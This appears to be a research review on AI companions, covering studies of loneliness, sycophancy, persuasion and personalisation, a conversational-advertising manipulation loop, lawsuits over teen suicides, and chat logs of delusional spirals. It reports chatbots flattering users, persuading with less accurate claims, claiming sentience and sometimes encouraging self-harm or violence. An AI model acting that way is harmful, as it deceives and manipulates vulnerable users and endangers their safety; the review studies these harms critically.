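The strongest evidence that companions help comes from measuring loneliness right before and after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and rate their loneliness from 0 to 100.

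| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion helped about as much as a human stranger did, though a stranger is a low standard for human company. Each group had only 37 to 58 people after exclusions, too few to show that the two are equally good, and the groups started at different levels.

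In the next experiment, people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. After a chat, they were on average about 6 points less lonely than before it, and about 5 points less lonely than a control group who only answered the daily questions.

It is less clear that the benefit lasted until the next day. Loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day in the control group, and no faster in the companion group. If the effect of the chats had grown over the week, people should have started each session less and less lonely compared with the controls. The chats seem more likely to have given short-lived relief each day, although a week is a short time to detect a growing effect.

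In a third experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. The caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot that could only do things like arithmetic and unit conversion did not reduce it. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, and feeling heard explained more of the difference than how well they thought the chatbot performed. Human-like warmth therefore relieves loneliness, at least for the next few minutes, and a company that removed it would take some of that relief away.

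Users report similar benefits. In the same work, 19.5% of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and the Replika reviews that mentioned it averaged 4.7 stars, against 4.0 for the rest. In earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite, students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student and felt strongly supported by it. People who get nothing from an app tend to delete it, so reviews and user surveys overstate how much it would help a typical lonely person.

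### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Replika made no clear difference to loneliness, social health or relationships.

The trial ended with fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

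Many Replika users thought the chatbot had helped them socially, especially those who saw it as more human. But those users did not score better on a separate social health questionnaire. Users' reports of social gains may partly reflect how much they like the chatbot.

Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game group said they had continued playing, but only 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued using Replika. Most people assigned to Replika, who might never have downloaded it on their own, stopped using it, which suggests that companions don't hook everyone who tries them.

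A five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, had more favourable results. The researchers asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot socially every day, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and said they increasingly liked spending time with other people.

### Taking ChatGPT away

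Researchers can't easily find people who have never used AI, so Zhao's team paid users to stop. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a very small effect, since a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group only about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Mood and general well-being did not change. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

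This is surprising because 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not for company. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT replaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In written answers, about 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

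One result doesn't fit this explanation well. If ChatGPT was replacing human contact, the people who used it most each day should have gained most from stopping, but they did not. People who had had their accounts longer did gain more, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking other people.

The participants also knew which group they were in. Those in the two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group, and may have expected a break from AI to do them good. Dropout was 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group. The researchers found similar results after adjusting for this difference, but even a little bias could produce an effect this small.

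Zhao found that people became less lonely without AI and De Freitas found that they became less lonely with it, but the two studies made different comparisons. De Freitas compared a 15-minute chat with being alone or doing very little, while Zhao compared two weeks of normal AI use with two weeks in which people had to find help elsewhere. A chat could relieve loneliness at the time even if it replaced a phone call that would have done more good over a month.

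The products also differed. De Freitas's unemotional assistant gave a quarter as much relief as the caring companion. Zhao's participants mostly used ChatGPT as a tool, so they had little of that relief to lose. Stopping might feel very different to someone who relies on a companion every evening.

### A year with Character.AI

The longest study here, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed people who had chosen a companion for themselves. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Among the 331 still using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217.

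People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to do so a year later, and heavy users at the second survey tended to have lower well-being. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the association between heavy use and lower well-being. This fits Zhao's idea that AI replaces human contact.

The year-long study by Zhang and colleagues is weaker evidence than its length might suggest. Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The link was indirect and depended on chatbot use, human contact and well-being, all measured at the second survey. Someone who had lost friends during the year might therefore have become unhappy and turned to Character.AI as a result. The effects were also small, and nearly two-thirds of the original users did not take the second survey.

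### Feeling understood

A chatbot could also affect relationships without reducing the time people spend together. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Three groups discussed personal problems with different versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed their views, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

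People who talked to the sycophantic version of the chatbot spent as much time with others as those who talked to the neutral version, but found that time slightly less satisfying (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and the narrowing gap between the two accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction.

The researchers mainly compared the sycophantic AI with the neutral version, so the result shows that flattery is worse than neutrality. This helps a developer choose between the two, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to stop talking to chatbots. The no-chatbot group might have shown whether sycophantic AI makes people less satisfied than no AI at all, but that group answered only the first and last surveys.

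In this trial, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it remembered nothing from earlier chats. In Kirk's trial, that feeling declined. The topics may explain the difference, since half of Kirk's participants debated policy, while everyone with a chatbot in this trial asked for personal advice. The models also differed, and Kirk's weekly questions covered feeling connected to the AI as well as feeling understood.

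In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. By the end of the three-week trial, people who had used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family.

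## Can a trusted agent change what people believe, buy or disclose?

People take personal problems to flattering chatbots, and how much this matters depends on how the advice affects them. There is much better evidence about agents' influence on beliefs than on purchases or disclosure, and it suggests that an agent may not need people's trust to influence them.

### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

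The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own. The table shows how ratings after an approving reply differed from ratings after a disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

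| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels. Approval also changed what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received approval, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

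Approving replies raised trust in the chatbot by 6% to 9%, but trust does not seem to explain why the replies changed people's judgments. Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted the adviser less than those told that a person had, yet its approval changed their judgments just as much. A warm, human-like tone made no difference to their judgments. Approval had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

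The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. They compared an agent that told people they were right with one that told them they were wrong, so much of the gap could come from the critical agent persuading people that they were at fault. Cheng and her co-authors tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran the three-week sycophancy trial, did use a neutral chatbot in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise to them. But this experiment suggests that flattery does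 less damage, compared with an even-handed reply, than the table implies.

A flattering chatbot could also leave a quarrel unresolved without changing anyone's view of it. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one had a slightly stronger sense that they had already talked the situation through, and expected that making a friend or partner understand it would take slightly more effort.

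### Does flattery push people further the way they were leaning?

An experiment that included people without a chatbot had more reassuring results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made each decision alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

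The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever the person was leaning towards, raising 63% more arguments for it than against it. Even so, the chats narrowed the gap between the choices of people leaning towards sharing the money and those leaning towards keeping it, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the two sides to move apart. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought the two sides together less, but it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot.

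People can learn from slanted advice. If a chatbot gives eight reasons for a choice and five against, the five may include something the person hadn't thought of. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so only unusual amounts mislead them. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings, which fits this explanation.

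It is unclear how well people discount flattery elsewhere. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately weak business ideas or pretending to be someone else. But people who post about flattery are probably better than most at spotting it, and Cheng's participants often mistook it for objectivity.

The subject of the advice may explain why the two teams reached such different conclusions. A chatbot advising on an investment has information the user lacks. In a quarrel, it has only the user's side of the story, so it can offer little to offset the slant. Running Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on real quarrels, with a no-chatbot group, would test this.

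Opinions on public policy seem harder to shift by flattery alone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three topics, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version made no clear difference to how often people changed their opinions, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

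Its results on user approval are more useful. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, a version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version. Yet participants trusted the accurate version less than the default and found it less respectful. They rated the two versions with extra flattery no higher than the default. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

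Current models may therefore already flatter people about as much as most users want. This also fits Ibrahim's experiment, in which most participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot to a neutral or a challenging one. A company would gain little approval by adding flattery but could lose some by removing it.

### What warmth does to accuracy

A friendly agent can also mislead people by being wrong more often. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions.

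The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 10 points on every test.

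The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. A companion app is likely to receive more messages of both kinds than a coding tool.

Almost any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model did worse on one. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were shorter, but the increase was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

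The most convincing check was to train three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models', so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. Instructing unmodified models to be warm also made them less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

A warm model doesn't have to be inaccurate, because a developer can reward warmth and accuracy together. The five models tested are also older than those in current products. Nobody acted on the wrong answers, so the experiment shows a fault in the models rather than harm to users. But experiments on trust found that a friendly manner can make people trust a chatbot slightly more. If a company trains for warmth without checking accuracy, its users could trust the agent more as it becomes less reliable.

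### More arguments or better-aimed ones?

Sycophantic agents follow the user's opinion, but researchers can also instruct an agent to change it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 UK adults. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group whom no model had tried to persuade.

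The models shifted people's views by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. They were less persuasive when they tailored moral appeals to the listener's values than when they had only the simple instruction. The best explanation seems to be the number of checkable claims they made. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

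The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. More than a third of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later.

Personalisation added very little. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on further details such as age and political party. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. At the rough rate above, the average gain is about what one or two extra claims would add.

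Other experiments have found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study by Salvi and colleagues in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person. With personal information about its opponent, GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate, and its odds of persuading people were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. These two figures appear to be the same result, because raising even odds by 81.2% gives a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. The comparison changes both the debater and the information, so it doesn't show how much the information contributed.

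Inaccurate personalisation can backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the reader's demographic group raised more in donations than generic appeals in only one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both.

### From opinions to petitions, donations and purchases

Changing someone's opinion is of little use to an advertiser unless the person then acts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatting with AI leads people to act, using eight real petitions and 14,779 UK adults. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The chats lasted about seven minutes.

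Persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. They also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by an average of £0.08. The control group talked to an AI about something unrelated, so the results include the effect of spending seven minutes thinking about a cause, some of which a leaflet might have achieved. Participants were also paid to take part, whereas most people can close a chat that tries to persuade them.

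The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that most increased petition signing. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies). The chats mostly changed the attitudes of people who did not support the petition, but mostly got signatures from people who already did. Similarly, an agent selling tents may not need to convince anyone to want one if it can find people who already do and get them to buy today.

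Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, and they warn that we may learn little about behaviour from studies of attitudes. The warning is reasonable, but they compared only 15 sets of conditions in one study and eight in the other. Even with 15 points, the data could be consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction.

Donations are the closest these experiments come to purchases, and the results give little support to the idea that trust leads to spending. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's expressed personality and how emotional its language was while it asked people to give to charity. These changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much people gave.

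Users may not notice when someone has paid for a recommendation. Participants in the dark patterns study readily objected to obvious selling, but a paid recommendation in the middle of useful advice would be harder to spot. Cheng's results also show that labelling advice as AI-written doesn't weaken its influence. A "sponsored" label might work better, because it gives people a reason to doubt the advice rather than just naming its source.

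A good test would show people the same sponsored recommendation with a clear label, a faint label or no label, and include an unsponsored answer for comparison. It would record what they bought and whether they could say afterwards who had paid for the recommendation. It would be most relevant to OpenAI's Sponsored Agents and to apps that place ads inside conversations.

### Self-disclosure

Human-like cues could increase or decrease disclosure. Someone may confide more in an agent that seems to care, but someone with an embarrassing problem may prefer a machine because it can't think less of them. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to AI than to other people. In the 2003 desert survival experiment, by contrast, students made fewer personal remarks when they believed their partner was a program. The topic probably matters, since deciding what to save from a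 plane crash gives people little reason to fear judgment.

Experiments that vary the agent's manner have found only small effects. In Kirk's month-long trial, relationship-seeking models made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes Komura and Nomura's comparison of two conversational styles. The styles differed in social presence and in some features of the language people used when disclosing personal information, but not on other measures. The difference in language doesn't mean that people revealed anything more sensitive.

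Repeated use may matter more than the agent's style. People who confide a little every evening will eventually give a company a detailed record of their lives, even if no single chat is unusually revealing. OpenAI already uses conversations to choose ads, and its researchers have searched conversations for signs of loneliness, though this doesn't show that any company uses loneliness to choose ads. A later owner may also have other plans for the record, which is one reason state attorneys general object to the sale of Character.AI.

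### Rosenberg's feedback loop

Louis Rosenberg, an engineer at the company Unanimous AI, argues that the real danger comes from putting persuasion, personal data and live reactions together. He has been thinking about this for a long time, having applied for a patent on "conversational advertising" in 2005. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, sets out the argument for chatbots and animated characters. It runs roughly as follows:

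1. A sponsor gives a conversational agent a goal, such as getting someone to buy a particular car.
2. The agent says something intended to move the person towards that goal.
3. The system measures the person's reaction from their words, and perhaps from their voice, face and pupils.
4. The agent adjusts its approach to get a better reaction, and the cycle repeats.
5. The company stores what worked, so the agent becomes more effective with that person over time.

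Rosenberg compares manipulation by a conversational agent to a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat turns the heating up or down until the room matches the setting. In the manipulative version, the sponsor's goal replaces the temperature setting and the person replaces the house. He concludes that regulators should ban companies from "closing the loop" around people to persuade them.

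Human salespeople already read their customers and adjust their pitch, but Rosenberg argues that software can also detect expressions too brief for a person to see and remember every earlier conversation. The customer learns nothing by reading the agent's face, because the company can make it show any emotion that helps the sale.

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) extends the argument to AR. In one example, a man who wants a new car is sitting in a coffeehouse wearing AR glasses. While he looks away, the glasses add a lifelike couple to the next table, who start chatting about the car they have just bought. He never learns that they are an advertisement. The system tracks his gaze and pulse, and when he seems more interested in the engine than the sound system, the couple talk more about the engine.

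### Which steps have support

Companies can give an agent a goal. Researchers did so with a few lines of instructions in every persuasion experiment above, and OpenAI is already testing agents that work for advertisers.

An agent can also read people's reactions in text and respond to them. Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to Rosenberg's loop in their 2025 experiments. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the software picked the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies, as Chai's did to prolong chats. This increased persuasion modestly, by 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones.

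Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of this advantage may come from answering the person's own objections. But a nine-minute conversation has room for many more claims than a short message, so we can't tell from this comparison how much adapting to the person contributed.

The idea that agents will read emotions from people's bodies is much closer to an engineering forecast. Rosenberg cites research showing that software can detect emotion from tiny facial movements and changes in blood flow, but detecting an emotion is not the same as using it to persuade someone. Any test of whether agents can use detected emotions to persuade should also distinguish how persuasive people find an agent from how much their attitudes change, as *Sensed but Not Told* does.

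Current devices provide only some of the signals Rosenberg has in mind. Smart glasses such as Ray-Ban Meta have microphones and an outward-facing camera, which can pick up the wearer's voice and surroundings but not the wearer's face. The sensors he describes in the Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 headsets mainly track the room, head and hands. He says AR devices could include heart-rate monitors, eye trackers and brain sensors. He also says that many immersive devices already track facial expressions, eye movements and vital signs, but that claim is too broad to apply to ordinary smart glasses.

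The coffeehouse scene would also require a virtual couple who look and sound real and stay fixed in their seats as the man moves his head, and a display wide enough to show them. According to Rosenberg, today's smart glasses only add notes to what the wearer sees. A voice in the wearer's ear recommending the car is much more feasible and needs no virtual people.

The thermostat comparison also makes the task sound easier than it is. A thermometer directly measures the temperature a thermostat controls, but a smile or a widened pupil is only a rough guide to what someone believes. A person may look more alert because they have spotted a flaw in the argument. Even an accurate measure of agreement could mislead the system, since the strategies that best changed people's attitudes to the petitions were not the best at getting signatures. Adjusting to a misreading could also be less effective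 than not adjusting at all, as it was when donation appeals addressed the wrong group.

### Are the effects of personalisation too small to matter?

The strongest evidence against Rosenberg is that personalisation added less than half a point in the largest experiments. If knowing someone's opinions, age and politics helps little, it is hard to see why knowing their pulse would help much.

He could fairly answer that these experiments tested something else. Most persuasion experiments involve one chat with a stranger, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most studies tailor messages to people's opinions or demographics. A companion app might have a year of conversations about someone's marriage, debts and insecurities, and could learn which arguments had worked on that person before. Political arguments may also be unusually hard to tailor, because the same few facts matter to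 almost everyone, while the best reason to buy a particular car varies more from person to person.

These are good reasons not to extrapolate from the small effects, but they are not evidence of large ones. A direct test would give the same agent the same goal over several weeks and vary whether it could access people's past conversations and live reactions. It would measure purchases as well as opinions, because different things may influence them.

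Rosenberg's loop may be a less important risk than the time people already spend talking to an agent. In the petition experiments, all eight strategies worked, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the hard part of getting people to act may be getting them to engage with the AI at all. A campaign group or advertiser has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot for seven minutes, but a companion app that people use for an hour a day already has that time and could influence them with ordinary arguments.

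## Who has been harmed, and who is most at risk?

Trials of chatbot use have found small average effects on well-being, but they can easily miss rare, severe harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely include no such case, while a service with a billion users would harm 100,000 people. The evidence on severe harm comes from lawsuits, chat logs and users' own accounts. Most of it starts with people who say a chatbot harmed them, so it is better at showing what the harm looks like than how often it happens.

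### Lawsuits over deaths

In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company, after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. She sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders weeks earlier. She alleged that her son had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrawn from offline activities, according to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

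The judge let most of the claims proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge also rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as free speech. The parties later settled, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), so no court decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

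Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame. Particle News reports that OpenAI's defence cited Adam's existing risk factors and Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). After the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers who seem distressed.

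Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o with too little safety testing and that ChatGPT contributed to several suicides and psychological injuries. In February 2026, a judge grouped 12 suits into one proceeding (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order is procedural and makes no finding about ChatGPT.

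The plaintiffs make their fullest argument about design in their memorandum to the court. They allege that OpenAI fostered dependency through five features: a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that convey human-like empathy, sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going, and constant availability. The experiments described earlier support the claim about sycophancy better than the claim about memory. Approving replies made people less willing to repair a quarrel, but memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk's month-long trial. Neither experiment studied people in a crisis.

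*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. A state may be able to win a case over misleading safety claims without proving what caused any one death.

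In the same week, lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. They allege that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him he was bound to suffer. They also filed suits for two people who they say developed psychosis after months of using ChatGPT and are now recovering. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports a similar case against Google, whose Gemini chatbot allegedly helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

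Chat transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote, but not that the person would have lived if it had written something else. Showing that one design choice, such as memory or flattery, changed the outcome is even harder. The lawsuits could produce better evidence, because the plaintiffs expect to search terabytes of company data, but Garcia's settlement ended that possibility in her case. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, Courthouse News reports, but that ruling was also procedural. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families still waiting in November to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

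### The chat logs of delusional spirals

Outside the courts, the most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 391,562 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots showed signs of delusion. About half the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One participant died by suicide.

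The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, which they call codes. Some codes apply to the user's messages, such as expressing a delusional belief, and others to the chatbot's, such as claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three messages before it as context. The researchers also labelled 560 messages themselves, and the model's labels matched their majority label 77.9% of the time. Agreement varied widely between codes, and for chatbots overstating their abilities it was barely better than chance.

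Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. One told a user that their idea was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages.

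The chatbots' responses to people in crisis were inconsistent. Two researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 and 82 of them. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. After violent messages, it encouraged the user 33.3% of the time and discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by mixing up the two figures.)

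Moore and colleagues also looked at how long conversations continued after each kind of message. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to the messages:

$$\log R = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma p$$

*R* is the number of messages left in the conversation, *x* is 1 if the current message has a given code and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the message's relative position in the conversation. With natural logarithms, the code multiplies the expected number of remaining messages by about $e^{\beta}$, so a β of 0.69 doubles it. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest from either side, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

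These results suggest that romantic messages tend to appear in long conversations, but they don't show that romance keeps people talking. If *p* is the fraction of the conversation already over, the equation mostly compares long conversations with short ones. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages left, while one halfway through a 14-message conversation has seven. A chatbot's declaration of love might hold a user's attention, but a user who is already in love might also stay longer and prompt more declarations. The paper's abstract allows for both explanations, but its conclusion goes too far in saying that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

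The sample also limits the study. The researchers recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who chatted just as much without being harmed. Flattery is common throughout these logs, but it may be almost as common in the logs of unharmed users. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

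The research also has ties to both sides of the litigation. Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, helped the researchers find participants, and OpenAI supported the work with a gift and credits for using its models. Neither tie makes the transcripts less real, and journalists had separately confirmed the events behind some of them. The study is strong evidence that chatbots have joined in people's delusions and sometimes encouraged dangerous plans, but it can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether these 19 people would have become ill without using one.

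### Is "addiction" the right word?

Many people who worry about their own use describe it as an addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments and found three patterns:

- **Escapist Roleplay.** The user becomes absorbed in interactive stories.
- **Pseudosocial Companion.** The user depends on the chatbot as a friend or partner.
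- **Epistemic Rabbit Hole.** The user can't stop pursuing questions and answers.

In all three, in their view, a chatbot gives people exactly what they want for almost no effort. Telling the three apart could matter for treatment. For example, finding a substitute activity seemed to help people absorbed in role-play more than it helped others.

Shen and colleagues compared the posts with six signs of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, it changes their mood, they need more and more of it to be satisfied, stopping causes distress, it conflicts with the rest of their life, and they return to it after quitting. Posters described several of these signs, including conflict and relapse. But the researchers had searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they were bound to find people who described their use that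 way. The posts show that some people feel they have lost control, but they don't establish that chatbot addiction is a distinct disorder.

The study also includes a 2025 example from Character.AI, whose account-deletion dialogue warned people that they would lose "the love that we shared". This wording was part of the app, not a character's reply, so identifying it as a design choice requires no guesswork about what a model learned in training.

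Other users described a more practical kind of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four, about a quarter, said they felt dependent, but their scores on existing questionnaires did not indicate dependence. They described using chatbots constantly, for efficiency, and handing over tasks they could have done themselves. Some felt that their abilities and confidence were fading.

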